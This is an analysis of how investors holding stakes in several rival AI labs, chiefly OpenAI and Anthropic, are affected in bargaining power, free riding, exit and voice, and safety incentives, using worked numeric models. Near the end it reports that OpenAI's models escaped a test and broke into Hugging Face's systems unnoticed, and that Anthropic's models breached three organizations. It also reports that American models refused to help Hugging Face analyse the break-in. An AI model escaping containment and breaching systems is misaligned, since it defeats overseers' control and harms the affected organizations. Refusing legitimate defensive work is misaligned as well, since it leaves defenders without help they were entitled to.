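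Investing in several rival labs looks worse for investors' bargaining power when many of them do it. An investor that drops the old rule against backing rivals gains an alternative, but when dozens drop it, every lab gains dozens of possible backers. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. The firms that led the round included Altimeter and Sequoia, which also owned part of OpenAI, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic named 31 investors in its announcement, and at least 13 of them had stakes in OpenAI, according to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026). Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to replace those 13, perhaps on worse terms.

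### Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft shows how better alternatives change a lab's bargaining power. When OpenAI depended on Microsoft's cloud, Fortune (2023) called the power to withhold computing Microsoft's "trump card".

OpenAI then found other suppliers. Its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft let it run non-API products on other clouds. In November it signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, according to a timeline in *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*. Index.vn reports that in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded the cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years. Microsoft's alternatives had improved too, since it was building its own models and had invested in Anthropic, but it had no other partner on OpenAI's scale.

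The February deal also made Amazon the only outside cloud company to offer Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that build and run AI agents. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, and it was unclear whether Frontier could run on Amazon's cloud without breaching them. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action (Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). Microsoft executives reportedly thought the plan would violate at least the spirit of their contract. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with the company's position told the newspaper. Reuters could not verify the report, and BTW Media found no record of a lawsuit.

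A lawsuit could have hurt both OpenAI and Microsoft. It might have delayed Frontier and put Amazon's money at risk. 张, citing the Financial Times's sources, writes that Amazon agreed to pay the full $50 billion only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. But Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would have lost about $2.5 billion for every $10 billion that a lawsuit took off OpenAI's value. OpenAI was also one of Microsoft's largest customers.

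Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on April 27.

| | Before | After April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products only through Azure | any cloud, but products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models, through 2032 | exclusive | non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | yes | none |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | could end once a panel verified AGI | through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, with a cap on the total |

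OpenAI gained the freedom it needed for its deal with Amazon. Microsoft's main compensation for giving up its exclusive rights was that it no longer has to share with OpenAI the revenue from models it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Shareholders may have thought Microsoft got the worse of the bargain, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

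The renegotiation fits the bargaining model fairly well. Amazon's offer improved OpenAI's outside option, and Microsoft's contract ensured that Microsoft got something in return for giving up its exclusivity. The main change was that OpenAI had gained another large backer. Microsoft's small stakes in Anthropic and Mistral explain little of the renegotiation. However, Amazon was also an investor in Anthropic. If it had felt bound to stay loyal to Anthropic, OpenAI would have had to look elsewhere for $50 billion.

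The announced terms contain no new safety condition. Before April, Microsoft could have offered to let OpenAI sell through Amazon in return for, say, outside testing of new models. It gave that permission in return for money and first access to OpenAI's products, so it can no longer trade that permission for testing.

### Small stakes and free riders

Few of the funds that back both labs could bargain as Microsoft did. A small shareholder that presses a lab to be careful bears the whole burden, while all the shareholders benefit. Each would therefore rather leave the work to someone else, which economists call the free-rider problem.

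An investor that cares only about its returns will press the lab if

q × s × B > k

where B is the amount the safety measure would add to the lab's value, s is the investor's share of the lab, q is how much its pressure raises the chance that the lab acts, and k is the cost of applying the pressure. That cost includes lawyers and technical advisers, and the risk that the lab will leave the investor out of its next funding round.

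Suppose the measure would add $5 billion to the lab's value and pressing for it would cost an investor $20 million. An investor with 11% and a board seat might raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points. It would press for the measure, because it would gain 0.3 × 0.11 × $5 billion, or $165 million, on average. An investor with 1.5% and no seat might raise the chance by only 5 points and gain less than $4 million on average. It would stay quiet, even though its effort would be worth an average of $250 million to the shareholders as a group.

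The larger investor in this example resembles Accel at Facebook or Benchmark at Uber. The smaller one resembles Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed or Iconiq, which each hold 1% to 2% of Anthropic. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital is the only outside investor on Anthropic's board, according to Shopifreaks.

Comparing percentages makes today's investors look weaker than they are, because the labs are worth so much more. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a 1.5% stake was worth about $14.5 billion. An accident that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the holder of that stake $145 million, enough to justify hiring many experts. In the example, a 1.5% investor with a board seat could gain $22.5 million by pressing the lab, slightly more than pressing would cost. The lack of a seat may therefore matter as much as the size of the stake.

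Investors can also pool their shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in 2024 Menlo gathered money from many small investors into a $750 million vehicle, which it controlled and used to buy more of Anthropic. The manager of such a vehicle can act for everyone in it and could share the cost among them, but still risks its own relationship with the lab.

Splitting a fund between two labs makes free riding somewhat worse, since the fund owns a smaller share of each. But the labs' high valuations matter far more. At the May valuation, $3 billion would have bought about 0.3% of Anthropic, and a fund that invested all $6 billion there would still have owned only 0.6%. Amazon and Google each own a larger share of Anthropic than Accel owned of Facebook, so free riding is a smaller obstacle for them.

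### What a second stake costs in information

An investor with a stake in a lab's rival can also lose access to information about what the lab is doing. *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) reports, citing sources, that OpenAI asked investors to avoid five rivals in October 2024, while it was raising $6.6 billion. Three were developing large models: Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever). The other two, Perplexity and Glean, sold AI search tools.

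OpenAI's request that investors not back rival startups was not legally binding and did not cover investments already made. One of The Information's sources said OpenAI would not punish investors who later backed a competitor. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz already owned parts of both OpenAI and xAI, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups* (2024).

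Elon Musk and his company xAI called such requests an illegal boycott, and Musk asked a federal court to ban them. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to provide a sworn statement from Altman. In the statement, Altman denied making loyalty a condition of investing. He said the limit on confidential information applied only to investors who had ongoing access to it and made "non-passive investments" in competitors, and that he understood such a limit to be standard in the industry.

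The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes Altman's statement but does not settle whose account is right. The judge gave the press reports little weight because they were hearsay, and noted that xAI had not produced a statement from any investor. xAI's finance chief said one venture investor had told him it would not back xAI because of OpenAI's demand, but this was also second-hand, and xAI submitted it too late.

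The press reports and Altman's statement may both be largely true. OpenAI could have asked investors to avoid its rivals, left them free to refuse, and warned those with special access that they would lose it. At some point Altman told colleagues that OpenAI had "the leverage to ask for a soft promise" from new investors, and that only a few companies could ever ask for this. The message is reproduced in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*. OpenAI had this leverage because many investors wanted its shares, so if one refused, it could sell to others.

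Altman's exemption for passive investments matters for safety because it leaves the restriction falling mainly on investors who want to be closely involved with both labs, and these investors are best placed to notice a problem and raise it with managers. A fund that bought 1% of Anthropic and took no part in running it would keep its access to OpenAI's information, though a fund that small might have had little access to begin with.

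Investors with strong contracts, or with enough staff to keep the two investments apart, can apparently hold stakes in rival labs without losing their access. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a BlackRock executive, sat on OpenAI's board while funds affiliated with BlackRock invested in Anthropic, according to iTiger's *Capital Shows No Allegiance*. Microsoft invested in Anthropic and kept its license to OpenAI's models.

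### Selling one lab and keeping another

Economists call an investor's attempts to change a company from within "voice" and the sale of its shares in that company "exit". Edmans, Levit and Reilly (2018) argue in *Governance Under Common Ownership* that holding stakes in several companies can strengthen both, contrary to the usual view that it leaves an investor too little attention for each company.

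The argument is that investors may sell shares because they know a company is doing badly or because they need cash. Buyers can't tell which, so they pay more than a bad company is worth. An investor with shares in only one company has to sell some of them when it needs cash, even if the company is doing well, while an investor with shares in many companies can sell the worst and keep the best. Buyers know this, so they take a sale by the second kind of investor as worse news and pay less. Managers who care about the share price then have more reason to keep that investor from selling their company's shares.

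Suppose a share is worth $100 if the managers have done their job and $60 if they haven't. Half of all companies are good, and the investor has a 50% chance of needing cash. An investor with one company sells whenever the company is bad, and half of the time when it is good. Buyers who see a sale therefore put the chance that the company is good at

βτ / (βτ + 1 − τ) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3

where β is the chance that the investor needs cash and τ is the proportion of good companies. They pay $60 plus a third of the $40 difference, or about $73. A good company's price averages about $87, because the investor sometimes has to sell it.

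An investor that owns many companies and needs little cash can raise it by selling only bad companies. If it sells every bad company and keeps every good one, shares trade at $60 in the companies it sells and $100 in those it keeps. Good management then adds $40 to the share price, compared with about $13 when the investor owned only one company.

Voice can improve for a related reason. An investor that could fix a company's problem might prefer to sell before others notice it. If the sale would fetch only $60, fixing the problem looks more attractive. But the investor also has a smaller stake in each company, so it gains less from fixing it. Edmans and colleagues find that voice improves overall only if the investor owns few enough companies and needs little enough cash. They also cite a 2017 study by Kang, Luo and Na, which found that institutional investors governed companies more effectively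 when they held large stakes in more of them.

The same economists reached a more mixed result in an earlier paper, *Governance and Comovement Under Common Ownership*. In that paper, an investor might sell a good company along with a bad one so that it seemed to be selling both because it needed cash. Managers would then have less reason to do well, since the investor might sell their company anyway.

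In AI, the "good" company in this model would be a careful lab, if carelessness lowers a lab's value. If a careless lab grew faster and its shareholders expected others to bear the damage, an investor following the model would keep its stake in that lab and sell its stake in the careful one.

The model also requires that the investor be free to sell. OpenAI's shares have no public market, and shareholders in a private company usually need its approval to sell. Even a stock market listing doesn't free earlier investors to sell at once, since companies going public generally impose a lock-up, often of about six months, during which those investors may not sell. Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual for its own listing, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*. Investors can't punish a lab by selling its shares until their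 lock-up ends.

Buyers must also be able to tell why the investor sold. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8% of Anthropic, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment. They had to raise money for creditors, so the sale revealed almost nothing about Anthropic. A sale by Amazon would also be hard to interpret, because Amazon might sell some Anthropic shares just to get under the 12% limit for converting its notes.

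Nonvoting stock is less of a problem. The model applies even to loans, because exit depends on the price of what the investor sells, not on its voting rights. The lack of a vote shouldn't deter buyers of Amazon's Anthropic shares either, since the shares would generally gain voting rights when sold.

Whether a lab's managers would care is harder to judge. Edmans and colleagues assume that a low share price hurts managers, for example by inviting a takeover or reducing what they get for their own shares. The founders' control of Anthropic makes a hostile takeover practically impossible. But a fall in the share price would still hurt them somewhat, because they own shares and may want to use the company's stock to pay employees and raise money.

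The theory also depends on how much the investor knows. In one extension of their model, Edmans and colleagues assume that an investor with stakes in several companies knows less about each than an investor with only one. If it knows much less, its decision to sell a stake reveals less than the single-company investor's would, and the advantage of owning several companies disappears. OpenAI's restriction on information could have this effect on the investors it covers.

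When a lab has not gone public, refusing to join its next funding round may be the closest an investor can come to exit. Edmans and colleagues describe a similar effect in banking, where cutting off one borrower damages its reputation more if the bank could have dropped others instead. Suppose Sequoia sat out OpenAI's next round and joined Anthropic's. Other investors might wonder what Sequoia knew, and some might offer OpenAI less. In the bargaining example, if the lab's outside option fell from $5 billion to $3 billion while the investor's stayed at $3 billion, the investor's share would rise from $4 billion to $5 billion. But unless Sequoia gave safety as its reason, OpenAI and others might assume it was worried about sales.

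## How a second stake changes what an investor gains from safety

An investor that could slow a lab down will do so only if it expects to gain. If its only holding is a stake in one lab, A, it gains when a safety measure protects more of A's value than the measure costs A. If it also owns part of a rival, B, it has to count the effect on B, because B may pick up some of what A loses.

Economists use "diversion" to mean the share of a company's lost business that goes to a given rival. If A delays a model and loses $10 billion of business, $6 billion of which goes to B, the diversion to B is 60%. The other $4 billion goes to other labs or stays with the customers.

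The investor's gain from a safety measure at A is the loss it avoids on all its holdings, minus the cost to all its holdings. For an investor with stakes in two labs, that is

r × H × (a − g × b) − C × (a − d × b)

where a and b are the investor's shares of A and B, H is what an accident would cost A, r is how much the measure reduces the chance of the accident, and C is what the measure costs A. The diversion rates are g for the accident (the part of A's loss that B would gain) and d for the measure (the part of its cost to A that B would gain).

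### An example with two labs

In an invented example, one investor owns 15% of lab A, and a second, hedged investor owns 15% of A and 5% of lab B. A safety measure would cost A $10 billion, $6 billion of which would go to B. It would also cut the chance of a $100 billion accident at A by 10 percentage points.

The investor with one lab would bear 15% of the $10 billion, or $1.5 billion. In return, its chance of losing $15 billion would fall by 10 percentage points, which is also worth $1.5 billion, so it would break even.

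Suppose that 60% of the loss from the accident would also go to B. The hedged investor's stake in B would earn it $0.3 billion from the measure, reducing the measure's net cost to $1.2 billion. The same stake would earn it $3 billion if the accident happened, reducing its net loss to $12 billion. Preventing the accident is worth 10% of that, or $1.2 billion, so the hedged investor also breaks even.

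The table gives each investor's net gain in billions of dollars as the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Owns 15% of A | Owns 15% of A and 5% of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the accident loss goes to B | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of the accident loss goes to B | 0 | −0.15 |
| The accident also costs B $40bn | 0 | +0.5 |
| 60% goes to B, and the measure cuts the chance of an accident by 20 points | +1.5 | +1.2 |

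A second stake can therefore make an investor care either less or more about safety. The investor cares less when the accident would be a lab-specific harm, meaning a loss that falls on the lab that caused it and may benefit its rivals, and when B would gain a larger fraction of what A loses from the accident than of what A loses from the safety measure. If the accident would be a shared harm, meaning a loss that also falls on other labs or on the whole economy, the hedged investor gains more from preventing it because they have more to protect.

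If the two diversion rates are equal, the formula simplifies to (a − d × b) × (r × H − C). The hedged investor then wants the same measures as the investor with one lab, but gains only as much from each as it would if it owned 12% of A and nothing else.

That smaller gain can still determine whether the investor acts. Before pressing A to adopt a measure, an investor has to find out whether the measure is needed, which might mean hiring people to examine the lab's tests and security. The cost of checking doesn't depend on the size of the investor's stake. With the figures in the last row of the table, a cost between $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion would deter only the hedged investor.

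No investor would spend a billion dollars on checking a lab, so this matters mainly for smaller measures or smaller stakes. If every gain in the last row were a hundredth as large, the investor with one lab would gain $15 million and the hedged investor $12 million, so only the investor with one lab would find a $13 million review worth paying for.

### Spending money or losing customers

Safety measures differ in how much of what a lab loses goes to its rivals. If A delays a model for two months, some customers will go to B. If A instead spends what the delay would have cost on security engineers, B gains almost nothing unless A raises its prices. In the first row of the table, if A spent $10 billion on security instead of delaying, the investor with a stake in only one lab would break even. The hedged investor would lose $0.3 billion, because its share of A's spending would be $1.5 billion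 and the protection would still be worth only $1.2 billion to it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar effect in an economic model of companies, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots, that buy access to one lab's AI and compete for customers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which doesn't drive customers away. An unsafe chatbot raises an agency's costs, and its competitors then sell more.

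In Tsoy's model, each agency spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Part of what it is protecting is business that would otherwise go to a competitor, and someone who owned every agency wouldn't pay to protect that. With two agencies, and as long as the lab has done little safety training itself, each agency wants

(2 / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

times as much training as a single owner of both would choose. Here γ runs from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. With β = 1, the agencies want about 15% more than the single owner if γ is 0.5, and about 35% more if γ is 0.9.

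The comparison with AI labs is loose because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and the competitors in the model are a lab's customers rather than rival labs. The result also doesn't mean that competition makes companies too safe, since the benchmark is industry profit, which leaves out harm to the public. Tsoy finds that the lab may spend too little even by that standard, because its customers don't pay it the full value of a safer model. The point that applies to investors is that competition for customers gives a company a reason to be safe, and this reason is weaker for someone who owns stakes in several competitors.

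### Which lab the investor owns more of

The relative size of the two stakes can matter more than their total. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and about 5% of OpenAI. With the same invented diversion rate of 60%, if Anthropic lost $10 billion, Amazon would lose $1.46 billion there and gain $0.3 billion at OpenAI. If OpenAI lost $10 billion, Amazon would lose $0.5 billion there and gain about $0.88 billion at Anthropic, a net gain of about $0.38 billion on its shares alone.

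An investor in that position has badly distorted incentives on safety at OpenAI. It would support measures that cost OpenAI more than they saved and oppose measures that saved more than they cost, because a healthier OpenAI would take business from Anthropic. This distortion begins once Anthropic gains more than about 34% of what OpenAI loses, because the investor's 5% stake in OpenAI is about 34% of the size of its 14.6% stake in Anthropic.

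Amazon's cloud contracts have the opposite effect, because a weakened OpenAI might not be able to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. Amazon would lose less if Anthropic took over OpenAI's customers and rented the same machines to serve them.

At a 60% diversion rate, a fund with equal stakes in both labs gains only 40% as much from protecting either lab as it would if it held only that one. The funds that hold 1% or 2% of each lab may therefore lose much more of their incentive than the investor in the example, which lost a fifth.

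### Adding a stake or splitting the money

The hedged investor in the example bought its stake in B with extra money and kept all its shares in A. An investor with a fixed sum has to sell some of its shares in A to buy shares in B. Suppose A and B have the same value, and the investor sells a third of its 15% stake in A to buy 5% of B. In the last row of the table, its gain falls from $1.5 billion to $0.7 billion.

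Owning less of A accounts for $0.5 billion of that $0.8 billion fall, and would have done so even if the investor had bought shares in a supermarket instead of a rival lab. Only the other $0.3 billion comes from owning a rival. Comparing a fund that holds two labs with a fund that put everything into one therefore exaggerates the effect of the rivalry between the labs.

Venture funds mostly split a fixed sum between the labs they back, while the large technology companies come closer to adding a second stake without shrinking the first. Amazon kept its Anthropic shares when it made its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, though it might otherwise have put some of that money into Anthropic. Google's stake in Anthropic is already close to its contractual cap, so it could hardly have invested much more there, whatever else it bought.

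### Owners of the whole economy

Some accidents would damage far more than two labs. Suppose the accident at A would also take $1 trillion off the value of other companies, for instance by disabling the software that banks and hospitals run on. Neither investor in the example owns any of those companies, so the $1 trillion makes no difference to either.

It makes a great difference to an index fund, which buys and holds shares in every company on a list instead of picking winners. If index funds together owned 1% of A, of B and of all the other companies, the original measure would cost them $0.04 billion, after counting B's gain. It would save them $0.04 billion on the two labs and $1 billion on everything else. If the measure cost A $50 billion instead of $10 billion, with 60% still going to B, the index funds would come out $0.84 billion ahead. The investor with 15% of A would lose $6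 billion, and the hedged investor $4.8 billion.

Condon (2021) makes this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner*. An externality is a cost that a company imposes on others, and an investor that also owns shares in the companies harmed will bear part of it. Condon argues that such an investor should want to stop the harm at its source whenever the investor's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit, even if the company causing the harm loses value.

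Condon illustrates this with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. If BlackRock forced Chevron and Exxon each to cut emissions by 40%, and their share prices fell by 20%, it would lose $6.3 billion on its holdings in the two companies. To estimate the benefit, she ran a standard economic model of climate change twice, once as a baseline and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed each year to 2100. She added up the difference in damage over a century and discounted it at 7% a year. By this estimate, BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of damage, leaving it $3.4 billion better off.

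Condon calls this an oversimplification that leaves out how energy markets would respond. Other producers might supply the oil that Chevron and Exxon didn't. A lab that held back a dangerous model would face the same problem if a rival released a similar one.

Gordon (2022) argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that index funds should stop trying to improve individual companies and work on reducing systematic risk. Investors spread their money so that one company's bad luck matters little to them, but owning more companies doesn't protect them from systematic risk, which affects the whole portfolio at once.

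His example is a bank so large that its failure would damage the whole economy. If activist shareholders want the bank to take bigger risks for higher profits, an index fund should side with the bank's cautious managers. The fund might give up some profit at the bank, but it would have more to lose across its other holdings if the bank failed. A frontier lab whose accident could disable other companies' systems would be in much the same position.

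Selling its shares in a dangerous company gives an index fund little protection, because the fund would still own shares in the other companies that an accident would damage. Gordon makes this point about oil companies. The fund is better off keeping its shares and arguing for safety, unless selling would put more pressure on the company.

Gordon's argument also implies that a diversified owner has little reason to prevent harm confined to one lab. If an accident at A would mostly send customers to B, owning both protects an investor against the loss. But owning two AI labs does not make an investor an owner of the whole economy. The argument therefore fits a firm like BlackRock, which has affiliated funds invested in Anthropic and also holds shares across the stock market, much better than a venture fund that holds OpenAI, Anthropic and a few dozen start-ups.

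### Why diversified owners may still do little

Much of the harm from an accident could fall outside any portfolio. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose A is worth $300 billion and causes $2 trillion of damage. Even if the victims sued and took everything A had, they would still bear about $1.7 trillion of the damage. An index fund would lose money from whatever part of that fell on other companies it owned, but not from the part that fell on households.

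Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, makes the same objection about climate change. Index funds count damage to large listed companies, but not damage to consumers or very small firms. They also invest mostly in rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of revenue for the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Gordon accepts part of this objection, noting that people whose savings are in the funds may have interests apart from their portfolios. Investors would gain little financially from preventing an AI accident that killed people without moving share prices.

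Investors also give the distant future little weight. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the world economy and could spend money in 2023 to produce $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. If it discounted the future at 2% a year, roughly the rate experts recommend for climate damage, it would spend up to $809 million. At 7%, closer to the stock market's rate, it would spend no more than $2 million.

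This objection is weaker for AI if serious accidents could happen soon. Over five years, discounting at 7% reduces the value of preventing a loss by about 29%, compared with 9% at a 2% rate. Condon's BlackRock example showed a net gain even with a 7% rate and a century of damage. Investors that plan to sell within a year or two may be a bigger problem for AI, because they will count a later accident only if the buyers of their shares worry about one.

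Fund managers keep very little of what they earn for their clients. If a manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, adding $1 billion to its clients' portfolios brings it an extra $500,000 a year in fees, enough to hire only a few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Managers can also free-ride on one another's efforts. Condon replies that big investors have reason to act together because their portfolios are so similar. Gordon adds that a manager could attract clients by advertising its work on systematic risk.

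A safety measure may help some of the manager's clients and hurt others. One firm can run hundreds of funds. A technology fund that owned 1% of A, but few of the companies an accident would damage, would lose about $0.4 billion from the $50 billion measure that helped the index funds. Tallarita looked at the 20 index funds with the largest Exxon holdings at the three biggest managers and found that, under plausible assumptions, many would lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, likewise stress that any serious effort to cut emissions has winners and losers, and ask who will force the losers to go along. In a 2024 book chapter with the same title, they conclude that strategies requiring large sacrifices are unlikely to do much about climate change, partly because managers owe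 duties to so many different clients.

A lab's directors might object that their duty is to their own company, not to the other companies its shareholders own. Gordon (2023) answers that the law already lets directors favor one group of owners, as in *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, where an oil company made its subsidiary pay out so much in dividends that the subsidiary had no cash for new exploration. Gordon asks why directors who may accommodate a controlling shareholder in this way may not do the same for diversified shareholders. The question matters less at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose directors already have duties beyond shareholders' returns.

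An investor's other holdings may also gain more from faster AI than from a safer lab. Suppose a delay at A would reduce the value of other companies by $200 billion because it would postpone the savings they expect from using AI. An index fund that owns 1% of every company would lose $2 billion, twice what it gained from the original measure. The loss would be much smaller if those companies could use B's model in the meantime.

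There is some evidence that other companies' shares rise as AI advances. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares moved closely with AI to those whose shares didn't. The more exposed companies earned higher returns, and the gap was wider around the release of new models. But much of the gap built up between releases, so it is a poor guide to what delaying one model would cost shareholders.

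This seems the most serious objection for AI. An index fund owns many companies that would pay for cleaner energy, but it owns far more that hope to profit from AI. It should still want to avoid an accident large enough to outweigh those profits, but if the risk is smaller, it might prefer that the lab release the model.

Even a diversified owner that wanted caution would struggle to impose it. Tallarita examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies and found that insiders owned more than 5% of the shares in two-thirds of them by index weight, a stake often large enough to frustrate outside investors. Outside investors have even less say at OpenAI and Anthropic.

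Index funds have begun to buy shares in Anthropic. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate by Intropic, which tracks index funds, that they could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. Anthropic offered about 1.1 billion shares at $83 each, so index funds might own 2% to 3% of the company. These funds also own shares in the banks and hospitals that an AI accident might damage, but they bought into Anthropic after the cloud companies and the founders had settled who controls it.

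### What real incidents did to customers and valuations

Whether a stake in a second lab gives an investor more or less reason to want safety depends largely on whether an accident at one lab hurts its rivals or sends them business. No study appears to have measured how customers or valuations moved between AI labs after an accident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest, matching 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to investors, but it doesn't examine fines, lawsuits or stock returns. Its results suggest that companies update their disclosures to reflect a harm only when someone can hold them accountable for it. If so, investors may never have to pay for many of the incidents.

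Valuations have been hard to study because the leading independent labs were private until Anthropic listed. Its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and fell below the $83 offer price within days, but other technology shares were also falling. OpenAI still has no daily share price, so nobody can check whether its value rises when Anthropic's falls.

In the best-known recent accident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the company's staff noticing for several days. If customers had thought only OpenAI was this careless, Anthropic would have been an obvious alternative. But a few weeks later, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026), Anthropic revealed that its own models had breached three organizations. Customers worried about rogue models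 then had less reason to switch between the two companies.

The attack also became a political problem for companies that had nothing to do with it. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were among the signers of an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ban prompted by OpenAI's accident would have hurt other developers, so the harm would have been shared even if OpenAI's direct competitors had gained a few of its customers.

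Some business did move after the attack, but the safeguards on American models seem to have caused this more than the accident did. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyze the break-in, but the leading American models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports fears that such refusals would send more customers to Chinese rivals. An investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic would recover none of the business lost to those rivals, so it would treat the cost of the safeguards almost as if it had a stake in only one of the labs.

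It is unclear how many customers followed Hugging Face for the same reason. GLM-5.2 was already gaining users before the attack. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase also run Chinese open-weight models, but Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* attributes this to cost, as these models are 60% to 90% cheaper than American ones.

The clearest case of business moving between OpenAI and Anthropic came after Anthropic set a safety limit. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic on February 27 and OpenAI replaced it a day later, according to Help Net Security's opinion article *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* (2026). Nearly all the business Anthropic lost seems to have gone to OpenAI,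 its main rival. Even without counting any public goodwill Anthropic gained, an investor with equal stakes in both companies could have supported the refusal and lost little on the contract itself.

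## Pressing one lab compared with pressing all of them

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon had another frontier lab's models within a day. An investor that persuades only one lab to be careful can run into the same problem. If lab A holds back a dangerous kind of model for six months and lab B releases a similar one during that time, A loses customers and the public is hardly any safer.

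Pressing a single lab makes sense when the danger comes mainly from that lab, for example because its security is poor. It makes less sense when the danger comes from how fast the whole industry is moving, because the lab's rivals may carry on. A safety rule that binds all competing labs avoids this problem. An investor with stakes in several labs has more reason to want such a rule than an investor with a stake in one, and may also be able to ask several labs for it.

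### The racing problem

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the standard model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down but make its AI more likely to be safe if it wins. Each team can improve its odds of winning by being a little less careful than the others, so they all cut back on precautions.

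How much the teams cut safety depends partly on their enmity, which is a number from 0 to 1 in the model. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, where a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. More enmity or more teams can make a disaster more likely.

This model doesn't include investors, but they are easy to add. An investor who owns only A gets nothing if B wins, which amounts to an enmity of 1. An investor with equal stakes in both has an enmity of 0. If an investor owns 15% of A and 5% of B, B winning is worth a third as much to it as A winning, so its enmity is about 0.67.

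Suppose the winner will be worth $1 trillion and the loser nothing, unless a disaster wipes out both. If the two labs are equally careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. By taking fewer precautions, lab A could raise its chance of winning to 60%, but its chance of avoiding disaster if it won would fall to 80%. The table gives the expected value of three invented holdings, in billions of dollars.

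| Holding | A stays careful | A takes fewer precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of A | 67.5 | 72 |
| 15% of A and 5% of B | 90 | 90 |
| 10% of A and 10% of B | 90 | 84 |

The investor with a stake in only one lab wants A to take the risk, but the investor with equal stakes doesn't. The investor with unequal stakes breaks even, so a slightly larger stake in B would make it oppose the risk.

All of this assumes that coming first is worth a lot. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the same assumption but warn that it may be false. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If that were true of AI, A could be careful alone without losing much, and an investor could get most of what it wanted by pressing A.

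Askell and colleagues also say that companies can cooperate on safety more easily when they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and would all suffer if nobody did. It helps too if a company loses little when others fail to reciprocate, and gains little by cheating while others cooperate. Holding shares in both labs improves several of these conditions for an investor, who shares in the gains of each, but not for a founder or an engineer whose shares are all in one lab.

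*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move and to who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A simple game is weak evidence of how companies behave. But if labs behave similarly, an investor that slows the lab in second place could make it more reckless later, when it tries to catch up, so slowing the leader would be safer.

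### What one lab's restraint achieves

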